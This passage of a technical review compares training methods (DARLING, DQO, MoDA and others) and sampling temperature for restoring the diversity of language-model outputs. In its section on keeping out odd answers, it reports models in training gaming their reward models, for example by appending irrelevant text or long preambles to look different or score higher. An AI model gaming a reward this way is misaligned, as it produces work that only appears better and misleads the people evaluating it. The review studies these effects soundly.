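GRPO removed about 60% of the distinct answers, and GRPO-Unlikeliness avoided a little under half of that loss. DARLING avoided all of it and had the best quality scores. But its count of distinct answers is only 0.21 above the checkpoint's, and Samuel and colleagues' confidence intervals on the same benchmark were at least ±0.3, so this isn't good evidence of recovery at 8 billion parameters. Still, the model gained 23 points of win rate without becoming more repetitive.

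Like DivPO's probability score, GRPO-Unlikeliness can reward unusual wording instead of new content. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that this limits the diversity gained. When the researchers replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer, the AlpacaEval win rate hardly changed (53.8%), but the distinct count fell to 3.59.

### Do quality and diversity rise together?

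The paper claims that optimizing for diversity also improves quality, because a varied group of answers lets the model explore more. This is plausible because GRPO learns from differences between answers, so near-copies give it little to learn from. But DARLING changes more than the reward, and its comparison with GRPO includes one of those other changes.

Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer and then across answers. DARLING averages over all tokens in the group, which removes a bias related to answer length. The GRPO baseline also averages this way, so the averaging method can't explain the difference in results. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DARLING drops this step, but the baseline in the main comparison keeps it.

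The division matters because it makes small differences look large. Eight answers whose rewards differ by 0.01 produce updates as big as those from eight answers whose rewards differ by 1, even if the smaller differences are just noise in the reward model. The paper reports both kinds of reward with and without the division:

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation? | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct count |
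|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity (DARLING) | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval, and the diversity reward adds the other 2.6. On Arena-Hard's creative prompts, the diversity reward adds only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. DARLING also leads GRPO by a wide margin on EQ-Bench, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of the two changes there.

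By contrast, the diversity reward accounts for most of the gain in diversity, since dropping the division without it raises the distinct count by only 0.20. But the reward works much better without the division. One likely reason is that when all eight answers already differ, their scores vary only with quality, and the division turns slight preferences into strong pressure towards one answer.

The same problem may have affected GRPO-Unlikeliness. The paper calls it a revised form of GRPO and reports no version without the division. If GRPO-Unlikeliness kept that step, its count of 3.53 should be compared with the 3.35 that DARLING's reward achieved with the division also in place. The classifier's advantage over a simple probability score would then be unproven.

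Quality didn't improve everywhere either. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, which cover mathematics and programming, DARLING's win rate was 31.1% and GRPO's was 33.9%, with overlapping margins of error. The headline quality and diversity scores also come from different sampling temperatures, 0.6 for the win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and 1.0 for the distinct counts. The paper's separate temperature sweep does measure quality and diversity together.

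DARLING provides good evidence that diversity can increase in chat without reducing quality, but its evidence that diversity improves quality is much weaker, amounting to two or three points on AlpacaEval.

### A classifier that resembles the test

DARLING's diversity score is similar to the measure used to evaluate it. NoveltyBench asked people whether pairs of responses were equivalent, across 1,100 prompts, and trained its classifier on their decisions. DARLING trained its own classifier on 1,000 of the same annotated pairs, mainly to handle longer answers. This classifier agreed with people on 78% of the 100 remaining pairs, compared with 79% for NoveltyBench's.

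The two classifiers use different underlying models, so they won't make all the same mistakes. But both are wrong about a fifth of the time, and both were trained on the same decisions. If both tend to treat a certain superficial change as a new answer, a model trained with DARLING can learn to make that change and get credit for it on the test.

In one published example, a user looking for a leather wallet asks for a single shop and says that no reasoning is needed. The 70-billion-parameter instruct model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. The answers are more varied, but they include reasoning the user had said wasn't needed, and the paper counts the two Bellroy recommendations as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ.

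The gain is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the classifier, because another team also found a gain with embedding distance, which doesn't depend on NoveltyBench's annotations. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a rerun of DARLING on Qwen3 8B with the original training recipe, in which average embedding distance across four tasks rose from 0.164 in the starting model to 0.229. This is some evidence of recovery, although part of the rise may come from more varied wording.

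### DQO and the volume of a group

DQO (diversity quality optimization), introduced by Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, scores the whole group at once. It converts each answer into an embedding of length 1 and puts the similarities between them into a table. The diversity score is the table's determinant, a single number that measures how much space the embeddings span. With two answers whose similarity is s, the table and its determinant are

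L = [ 1  s ; s  1 ],  det L = 1 − s²

Two identical answers score 0, two with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, two with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75, and two unrelated answers score 1. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two embeddings. With more answers it is a squared volume, and it falls to zero if any two answers are identical.

The determinant is meant to fix a weakness of average distance, which can be high when the answers form two tight clusters that are far apart. Chen and colleagues tested this by training models to recommend a city to visit. In 100 samples, the model trained with GRPO kept recommending the same city. A version of DQO that used average distance mostly recommended two cities, and the version with the determinant produced the most varied list. DARLING also averages distances between pairs, but it is less exposed to this problem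 because its classifier gives every pair either 0 or 1. No two classes can be unusually far apart, so splitting a group into more classes always raises the average.

DQO maximizes

E[ Σ r(x, y_i) + α · log det L ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the sum runs over the k answers in the group and α sets the weight of diversity. The logarithm causes trouble when answers are nearly identical, since it then falls towards minus infinity. In practice, DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the table. For two answers, the diversity term becomes log(4 − s²), which only ranges from 1.10 for identical answers to 1.39 for unrelated ones. To decide how much credit each answer deserves, DQO compares this term for the whole group with the same term when that answer is left out.

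Chen and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. They tested it on instruction following (the Dolly dataset), news summaries, short stories and mathematics (GSM8K). The ordinary baseline was GRPO for mathematics and PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm) for the other tasks. They also compared DQO with GRPO-Unlikeliness, which they call GRPO-likelihood, and with GRPO-entropy, which rewards randomness in token choice. Distinct-4 in the table is the share of four-word sequences that are unique among ten answers.

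| Method | Dolly, distinct-4 | Dolly, average reward | Dolly, best of ten | GSM8K, distinct-4 | GSM8K, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| GRPO-entropy | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 91.2% |

DQO is the only method in the table that does reasonably well on both tasks, but on each task another method is about as good. On Dolly, GRPO-Unlikeliness is nearly identical to DQO on every diversity measure Chen and colleagues tabulate. On GSM8K, GRPO-entropy solves slightly more problems than DQO, whether it gets one attempt (77.0% against 76.3%) or ten, though its answers are a little less varied.

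On Dolly, DQO has a higher average reward than PPO. This is surprising because PPO optimizes only for reward, and the scores come from a reward model of the kind used in training. Diversity may have helped DQO explore, or the PPO run may have fallen short of the reward it could have reached.

Varying the settings gives clearer evidence. Using eight answers per group instead of four raised DQO's distinct-4 on Dolly to 0.79, a sizeable gain in variety, with an average reward of 5.64, almost exactly PPO's. With only two answers per group, DQO was no more diverse than PPO. Raising α from 1 to 2 increased distinct-4 to 0.82 but lowered the average reward to 5.42.

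The measures in the table all count shared wording, which is a strange way to judge a method meant to vary meaning. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to rate diversity, and its ratings favored DQO's answers. A small human study gave consistent results. But the comparisons leave out the starting models, so they show that DQO produces more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning but can't show whether it recovers lost variety.

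### MoDA and its numbered roles

DARLING and DQO reward variety on every prompt, even a request for Albert Einstein's birthday. MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, tries to make variety optional. During training, the system prompt assigns the model a role numbered 1 to 6. The model answers the same user prompt in each role, and each answer earns more reward for being unlike the others. Users can then cycle through the roles to get several ideas, or leave the role out when they want one good answer.

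MoDA's reward is

reward = quality + 100 · gate · distance − penalties

The distance is half of 1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest other answer, so two copies of the same idea both get nothing. The gate is 1 if the answer passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the researchers score five answers from the starting model to the same prompt and compute

threshold = lowest score + a · (highest score − average score)

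The constant a controls how strict the gate is. If the five scores run from 2 to 9 with an average of 5, and a is 0.5, the threshold is 4. An answer can therefore be somewhat worse than the starting model's average and still earn the diversity reward. The quality term is meant to improve answers, but it levels off above the threshold. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

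The researchers trained MoDA on 8,000 general instructions and 2,000 open-ended prompts. They retrained DARLING on both this mixture and DARLING's original data, and also included DivPO. The next table shows results for Qwen3 8B with its optional reasoning step turned off. Embedding distance is averaged over two sets of open-ended prompts (Infinite-Chat and NoveltyBench) and two scientific tasks (proposing hypotheses and predicting future papers). Accuracy is averaged over seven standard benchmarks, without a role in the prompt. The last column is that average recalculated without HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

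| Model | Embedding distance | Accuracy, seven benchmarks | Accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.164 | 62.9% | 73.9% |
| DARLING, original data | 0.229 | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| DARLING, MoDA's data | 0.312 | 57.9% | 58.1% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 76.3% |

MoDA more than doubles the starting model's embedding distance, so it recovers diversity by this measure. DivPO also scores 65% above the starting model when averaged across tasks, a bigger gain than the paper's headline figures suggest.

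MoDA's 10.3-point gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. More than four fifths of it comes from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The starting model scored 22.2% on TruthfulQA, but 64.9% when allowed to reason first. DARLING and DivPO also made large gains on both benchmarks. Training may mostly have taught these models to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected format. On the other five benchmarks, MoDA gains 2.4 points, nearly all from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It loses about a point each on MMLU and IFEval, which is within the margin of error.

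In the same recalculation, DARLING with its original data lowers accuracy from 82% to 55% on MMLU and from 84.5% to 77.9% on GSM8K. The DARLING paper doesn't test its chat models on these benchmarks, so its results can't confirm or rule out these drops. The rival team's rerun may have used poor settings, but a 27-point drop is large enough to deserve an independent check. DARLING's high embedding distance on MoDA's data is misleading because it comes largely from the task of predicting future papers, where the quality rating fell from 4.25 to 2.33.

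### With and without the roles

The researchers trained several reduced versions of MoDA to find out which parts matter. In this comparison, embedding distance covers only Infinite-Chat, and all versions have a role in the prompt when diversity is measured.

| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, roles added to the prompt | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
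| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Rewards added, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Rewards added, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| One role instead of six | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Using the roles lowers MoDA's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The table doesn't include a diversity measurement without the roles, so only the accuracy results support the claim that leaving out the role restores ordinary behaviour.

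A version trained with one role gets most of the same gain in diversity, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the reward rather than the roles. But the paper gives two figures for MoDA's diversity on this task, 0.257 in this comparison and 0.482 in its main results. The reduced versions trained for two passes through the data and the main model for four, which could explain the gap, but MoDA's accuracy is 73.2% in both places. If 0.257 is right, MoDA is slightly less diverse on this task than DivPO, at 0.274. If longer training explains the 0.482, the one-role version might have reached it too.

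The headline figure has also changed between versions of the work. The abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue* on the ICML 2026 website reports a 29.1% gain in embedding distance. The full paper reports 265% on Infinite-Chat and 155.5% on average.

Turning on Qwen's reasoning step produces even larger, but more worrying, gains in diversity. Embedding distance on Infinite-Chat rises from 0.136 to 0.909, and the Vendi score reaches 9.04 out of a possible 10. Ten sensible answers to one question should at least share a topic, so almost unrelated embeddings suggest that some answers are off topic. The diversity-only version had an embedding distance of 0.993 and got nearly everything wrong. On NoveltyBench, the reasoning version's quality score falls from 4.90 to 3.39, even though that score gives extra credit for distinct answers. GSM8K accuracy falls from 90.3% to 83.9% even without roles, while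 average accuracy rises by a point.

For Infinite-Chat, the paper measures quality by benchmark accuracy without roles. Its claim that MoDA beats every baseline there on both quality and diversity therefore relies on scores from two different sets of answers.

### Keeping out answers that are merely odd

The methods differ most in how much low quality they tolerate in an unusual answer. Suppose a group has four answers. Three are copies of an answer with a quality of 0.9 out of 1, and the fourth is unrelated to them. Under DARLING, each copy has a diversity of 1/3 and gets a reward of 0.3, so the odd answer gets a higher reward if its quality is above 0.3. Under DQO with α = 1, the diversity bonus is 0.69 for the odd answer and 0.29 for each copy, so the odd answer needs a quality of about 0.5. MoDA doesn't reward the odd answer for being different until it passes the threshold, but after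 that, distance counts for far more than extra quality.

MoDA's gate is the firmest barrier in principle, and tests of reduced versions show why it is needed. Adding the rewards without a gate worked at a diversity weight of 1 but failed completely at 10, and MoDA itself uses a weight of 100. DARLING's version with added rewards worked well, probably because it first put them on the same scale. DARLING's classifier also limits what a model can gain from nonsense, since an answer already in its own class earns nothing more by becoming stranger. With embedding distance, a stranger answer can keep earning more until the distance reaches its maximum.

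All of these barriers rely on a reward model to recognize a bad answer, and a model in training can find ways around it:

- When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers in mathematics, the model solved the problem and then added irrelevant text to look different. They switched to a reward model that scores the whole response.
- DARLING's version with four-word sequences did something similar, adding reflections on how hard the problem had been.
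- MoDA made the GLM-4 9B model start its answers with needless preambles, because the reward model favoured long answers. Its NoveltyBench quality score fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the preambles restored about 0.6 points.

Answers that look varied can still have odd similarities or errors. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, Qwen3 8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night", including *The Night Fire* and *The Midnight Library*. MoDA did worse when asked for Black's reply to the chess opening 1. b3, as two of the six roles gave a move for White.

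### Comparisons still missing

None of these papers compares DARLING with DQO directly, and MoDA's experiments include only DARLING. However, both methods were compared with GRPO-Unlikeliness. DARLING clearly beat it on distinct count, while on Dolly, DQO only matched it. That hints at an advantage for DARLING, but the measures differ, and the division by standard deviation may have held GRPO-Unlikeliness back in DARLING's comparison. The MoDA paper uses the NoveltyBench prompts but doesn't report a distinct count, so its results can't be compared with DARLING's 5.49.

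None of the three papers tests ReDiPO, which reached a distinct count of 7.42 from the same Llama checkpoint that DARLING took to 5.49. ReDiPO could draw on the base model's answers, which these reinforcement-learning methods don't use. But DARLING raised quality a great deal, while ReDiPO didn't raise it. Training with ReDiPO and then DARLING might combine the two gains, since DARLING would start from a model with more variety to preserve.

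## Would a well-tuned sampling temperature have done as well?

A new training objective ought to do better than raising the sampling temperature, which requires no training. Many of the comparisons in the previous sections can't show whether it does, because they sample every model at one temperature, usually 1. Varying the temperature traces out a quality-diversity frontier for each model, and these comparisons use only one point from each frontier.

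Suppose that at temperature 1 a DPO model gives 3 distinct answers out of ten with a quality score of 7.4, while a model trained for diversity gives 5 with a score of 7.0. To judge the new training, we need the DPO model's score at a temperature where it also gives 5 distinct answers, say 1.3. If that score is 7.2, raising the temperature worked better than the new training. If it is only 6.0, the new training gave the same variety with a smaller loss of quality.

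Temperature 1 isn't a neutral choice either. Preference training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, so at temperature 1 an ordinary DPO model sits near the low-diversity end of its frontier. A higher temperature may give it more variety at some loss of quality. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a sampling method that looks poor at a fixed temperature may only need a different temperature.

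Researchers have overlooked the effect of temperature before. In the late 2010s, many of them trained text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates text and another is trained to distinguish it from human writing. They reported that GANs produced better text than ordinary models trained to predict the next word. But many of these studies measured only quality, which an ordinary model can improve at a lower temperature with some loss of variety. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) varied the temperature and compared the two kinds of model over the whole range of quality and diversity. The ordinary models did better throughout.

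### Token-level and sequence-level temperature

The usual sampling temperature, T, acts on one token at a time:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_w p(w)^(1/T)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v after the prompt and the text so far, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Sequence-level temperature applies the same formula to whole responses:

P_T(y) = P(y)^(1/T) / Σ_z P(z)^(1/T)

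P(y) is the probability of the complete response y, and the sum runs over every possible response z. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, so developers have to approximate sequence-level temperature through training, as Soft Preference Learning does.

Token-level and sequence-level temperature can give quite different results. Suppose a model that suggests holidays opens with "Beach" 60% of the time and then always describes the same beach. The other 40% of the time, it opens with "City" and picks one of four cities with equal probability. At a token-level temperature of 2, the beach falls to 55% and each city rises from 10% to 11%. At a sequence-level temperature of 2, the beach falls to 38% and each city rises to 15.5%. The results differ because token-level temperature flattens the choice between "Beach" and "City" regardless of how many answers can follow each word.

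Neither kind changes the ranking of the options it flattens, so Astrid stays ahead of Miriam at any temperature.

### How rare bad tokens ruin long answers

A high temperature lowers quality mainly because so many tokens would make no sense at any given point. Suppose that at every step one sensible token has nearly all the probability, and 10,000 junk tokens have a probability of 10^−8 each. Together the junk tokens have a probability of 10^−4, so about 2% of 200-token answers contain at least one.

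At temperature 1.2, each junk token's weight rises from 10^−8 to 10^(−8/1.2), or about 2 × 10^−7. That is still tiny, but there are 10,000 junk tokens, and an answer has 200 chances to pick one. The table also shows the effect of top-p, set to keep 95% of the total probability, and min-p, set to drop tokens less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Both filters act after the temperature has flattened the probabilities, which is the usual order.

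| Temperature | Junk per token | Answers with junk, no filter | With top-p | With min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.2% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 1.9% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 9.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% |

Top-p works until the sensible token's share of the probability falls below 95%, which happens just above temperature 1.5 in this example. Beyond that point, it includes thousands of junk tokens to reach 95%. Min-p is safer here because it compares each token's probability only with that of the most likely token, so the number of other tokens doesn't matter.

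Real models have several sensible tokens at many steps, and their junk probabilities vary, so the exact temperatures in this example don't apply to them. But the example shows why unfiltered sampling can look fine at 1.0 and fail at 1.4. It also suggests that short answers can be sampled at much higher temperatures than long ones. With ten tokens instead of 200, only 17% of unfiltered answers would contain junk at temperature 1.4.

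Sequence-level temperature wouldn't help in this example. Every step has the same probabilities whatever came before, so flattening the distribution over whole responses gives the same result as flattening it for each token. If Soft Preference Learning produces cleaner text than a high sampling temperature, the cause must be its training, not the flattening.

### Do the filters solve the problem?

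Filters such as min-p remove good rare tokens as well as junk. At temperature T, min-p at 0.1 keeps a token if its original probability is at least 0.1^T times that of the most likely token. That threshold is 10% at temperature 1 and about 3% at 1.5. If Astrid is the most likely name and Miriam is a fiftieth as likely, Miriam cannot appear until the temperature reaches about 1.7. A min-p baseline at temperature 1 is therefore less diverse than plain sampling, and min-p only becomes useful for diversity at higher temperatures.

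Top-p similarly reduces diversity at temperature 1. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) had pretrained models continue short passages from the models' training data. For OLMo, the effective number of different continuations was 297 with plain sampling and 287 with top-p, compared with 339 for the real continuations. A study that leaves top-p on for its baseline therefore slightly understates how diverse the baseline can be.

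Researchers also disagree about whether min-p is better than other filters. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat* and claimed that it improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it didn't support the claim. They found that the original human evaluation had omitted data and used statistical tests incorrectly. In their own benchmark runs, min-p had no advantage once every method received the same amount of tuning.

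Min-p has no clear lead in other comparisons either. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers drew 25 answers per problem and measured diversity only among the correct ones. The methods mostly followed the same quality-diversity curve as the temperature changed.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the temperature and cutoff for each filter on open-ended requests, then took the most diverse setting that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. Embedding diversity was 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with either top-p or no filter. The reported spreads range from 0.11 to 0.15, so this ranking is uncertain.

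The dispute over min-p has limited bearing on how to judge training methods. The critics argue that min-p is no better than other well-tuned filters, but they don't claim that a high temperature works without any filter. So a fair baseline could use whichever filter does best on a separate set of prompts.

### What temperature can't recover

Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe two problems that limit what temperature and filters can do. A model sometimes ranks valid tokens below invalid ones, and even when it ranks every valid token above every invalid one, its probabilities may be too steep.

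To see why steepness matters, suppose that two next tokens are acceptable at each of ten points in an answer, which allows 1,024 acceptable answers. Suppose also that each token in the model's ranking is r times as likely as the one above it. The two acceptable tokens come first, and everything after them has a total probability of r². Raising the temperature raises r:

| Temperature | r | Answers with no bad token | Effective number of acceptable answers |
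|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% | 21 |
| 1.9 | 0.3 | 39% | 222 |

At temperature 1, the model is usually right but effectively uses only 21 of the 1,024 acceptable answers. At 1.9 it uses about ten times as many, but most of its answers contain a bad token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities fall off geometrically like this and nearly all outputs must be valid, each additional point at which the model has a choice cuts the share of valid outputs it effectively uses by roughly half or more.

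A filter that kept exactly two tokens would solve the problem in this example, since the temperature could then be raised without limit. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a similar, idealized filter by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name a random US state. The filter was given the number of valid next tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, and it achieved full validity and full diversity. So the model had ranked the valid tokens first and lacked only a cutoff in the right place. Ordinary filters can't supply that cutoff, because the number of valid tokens changes from step to step.

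On open-ended requests, the model's ranking of next tokens is also wrong. Banayeeanzade and colleagues took a partly written answer, tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish each version, and had a judge model decide which results were acceptable. Good and bad tokens alternated far down the ranking. When the researchers removed the bad tokens from the first two steps and sampled normally after that, embedding diversity reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter. This suggests that the models can still produce good alternatives that ordinary filters can't keep without also keeping bad ones.

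A smarter sampler can get around some of these limits without retraining the language model. Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to detect positions where a random choice is likely to spoil a correct answer. In one word problem, for example, changing the price of a pair of cleats from 20 to 30 makes the final answer wrong. Their sampler takes the most likely token at such positions and uses a high temperature elsewhere. It had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than min-p on all three mathematics tasks, with the largest advantage at high temperatures. Training the classifier requires problems with checkable answers, so the method isn't a ready-made baseline for stories.

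Verine and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models: When Temperature Fails, Change the Loss*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary training. Lowering the temperature reliably makes outputs more accurate, but raising it often doesn't make them cover more of the good answers. They argue that raising it can widen coverage only if training has already pushed the model towards covering those answers. The losses they proposed gave a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage than ordinary training with temperature adjustment. This supports changing the objective, but they didn't test any of the preference-based methods compared here.

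### Which studies tuned their baselines?

An untuned baseline is a bigger problem when the new method has more diversity but lower quality than the ordinary model, because the ordinary model might match it on both at a higher temperature. If the new method is better on both, raising the baseline's temperature usually closes the diversity gap only by widening the quality gap. The table lists the decoding settings each study varied for its baselines and how the method's quality compared at the settings used in its main results.

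| Method and test | Settings varied for the baselines | Quality at the reported settings |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO, personas | Starting checkpoint's temperature | About equal to DPO |
| DivPO, story keywords | Starting checkpoint's temperature, DPO's β | Lower than DPO |
| DivPO, general instructions | None | About equal to DPO |
| DARLING | GRPO's temperature, from 0.2 to 1.2 | Higher than GRPO on most tests |
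| DDPO, in the ReDiPO rerun | None in the main results | Much lower than the checkpoint |
| ReDiPO | None in the main results, apart from three prompts asking for originality | Mostly close to the checkpoint |
| DQO, general instructions | None in the main results | Slightly higher than PPO |
| MoDA | None in the main results, apart from adding roles to the prompt | Higher than the checkpoint |

Lanchantin and colleagues did more than most to test their baselines, but they mainly varied the temperature of the starting checkpoint. On personas, they report that changing the temperature didn't fix the repetition and sharply reduced quality. This is unsurprising, because the checkpoint often broke the required format even at temperature 1. The offline DPO model rarely did, so there was much more room to raise its temperature, but they don't report testing it at other temperatures.

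The same gap affects the keyword lists, where DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO but scored 6.4% lower on quality. Sampling DPO at a higher temperature could also have added variety for a similar loss of quality. The sweep over DPO's β partly tests this, since a larger β also flattens the model's output distribution, but it isn't equivalent to raising the temperature. Five-word lists are also short enough to stay coherent at a fairly high temperature. Some of the 74.6% gain might therefore disappear against DPO with a tuned temperature, but the published results don't show how much.

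On general instructions, DivPO and DPO had nearly the same win rate at ρ = 0.4. To match DivPO here, a DPO model sampled at a higher temperature would have had to produce 46% more unique words with almost no loss in quality. That seems unlikely without a filter, since these answers average about 2,000 characters, but it is harder to rule out with one.

DARLING has the strongest evidence that tuning the temperature would not have done as well. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* compares DARLING and GRPO at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and reports that DARLING has the better trade-off. GRPO was already behind on distinct answers and most quality scores, so a higher temperature would have had to increase its diversity without lowering its quality further. The sweep stops at 1.2, which is reasonable for plain sampling but low for sampling with min-p.

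Temperature tuning is most likely to have done as well as DDPO, which lost so much quality in Samuel and colleagues' rerun that sampling a checkpoint at a higher temperature might have given a better trade-off between diversity and quality. It is less likely to have matched ReDiPO, which kept most of its quality. If other Qwen models are a guide, ReDiPO's large diversity gain on Qwen3 4B would be especially hard to match by raising the temperature.

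Among the methods that change the penalty, Soft Preference Learning faced the toughest decoding baselines, and it didn't clearly beat all of them.

### Restoring layers against raising the temperature

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced a block of layers in post-trained models with the corresponding layers from the base model. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they restored layers 12 to 17. They chose each block using a test in which the model has to pick a random digit or letter from a given range. The method requires no training, so it isn't a rival training objective, but it changes the model's probabilities in a way that temperature can't.

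They asked each model 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, and sampled 128 answers to each. Each cell below gives precision (the share of sampled answers that were correct), then coverage (the share of listed correct answers sampled at least once). Every run used min-p at 0.1.

| Model | Post-trained, T = 1 | Post-trained, T = 1.5 | Restored, T = 1 | Restored, T = 1.5 |
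|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% / 20.4% | 98.2% / 32.9% | 96.8% / 46.1% | 94.7% / 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% / 8.6% | 98.5% / 12.3% | 97.8% / 22.6% | 96.2% / 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.4% / 9.6% | 99.0% / 16.7% | 97.8% / 30.7% | 97.8% / 50.6% |

At temperature 1, restoration more than doubles coverage on all three models. Raising the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 instead achieves 49% of that gain on Llama, 26% on Qwen and 34% on Gemma. These shares are minimums, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test higher temperatures. At 1.5 the post-trained models are still slightly more precise than the restored ones, so their temperature could rise further before they became less precise than the restored models.

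Part of the gain from temperature may come from undoing min-p, which removes most of the rare answers at temperature 1. A comparison with plain sampling at temperature 1 would separate the two effects.

The researchers also had each model write poems and stories, which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on ten criteria for a total of 200 points. Each cell below gives quality, then embedding distance. The table leaves out Qwen because its published diversity figures at temperature 1 are identical for poems and stories, which is probably a copying error.

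| Model and task | Post-trained, T = 1 | Post-trained, T = 1.5 | Restored, T = 1 | Restored, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, poems | 79.0 / 0.144 | 82.0 / 0.170 | 75.4 / 0.240 | 81.5 / 0.280 |
| Llama, stories | 93.4 / 0.274 | 102.9 / 0.314 | 90.8 / 0.366 | 102.6 / 0.406 |
| Gemma, poems | 104.3 / 0.127 | 107.4 / 0.183 | 100.5 / 0.171 | 104.8 / 0.244 |
| Gemma, stories | 122.6 / 0.294 | 130.0 / 0.317 | 117.7 / 0.364 | 135.6 / 0.405 |

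The higher temperature improved both quality and diversity scores in all four rows. The judge's first criterion is how surprising and creative the writing is, which may favour higher temperatures, and human readers might not agree with its scores. On Gemma's poems, the post-trained model at temperature 1.5 beats the restored model at temperature 1 on both measures, so tuning only the baseline's temperature would reverse the result.

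But the restored models also improve at temperature 1.5. They are then 28% to 65% more diverse than the post-trained models at the same temperature, with similar quality in three rows and higher quality in the fourth. The effects of restoration and temperature therefore seem to add up. This is fairly good evidence that changing a model's probabilities can do more than raising the temperature alone, even though temperature accounts for a substantial part of the gain seen at first.

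### Different programs from a hotter model

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) tested temperature more thoroughly in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, on one programming benchmark. In their method, DRY-SFT, they have an instruct model write five solutions to a problem one after another, asking each time for something different from the earlier attempts. They then fine-tune the model to produce each solution from the problem alone, without checking whether the solutions are correct.

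One experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the problems in HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, and sampled 200 programs per problem at temperature 0.8. Pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, rose from 85.1% to 96.0%. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 75.7% to 73.5%.

They also ran the original model at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. Structural diversity in the table is the average difference between the syntax trees of two correct programs for the same problem, on a scale from 0 to 1.

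| Model | Temperature | Pass@100 | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 85.1% | 0.072 |
| Original, best temperature | 2.6 | 91.0% | 0.175 |
| DRY-SFT | 0.8 | 96.0% | 0.264 |

In Fithian and colleagues' figures, the best temperature achieves about 54% of DRY-SFT's gain in both problem coverage (pass@100) and structural diversity. This suggests a slightly different conclusion from theirs, which is that temperature recovers some coverage but not structural diversity. The remaining gap is clearer for structural diversity, where no temperature reached DRY-SFT's level. The five-point difference in pass@100 could be chance, because the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

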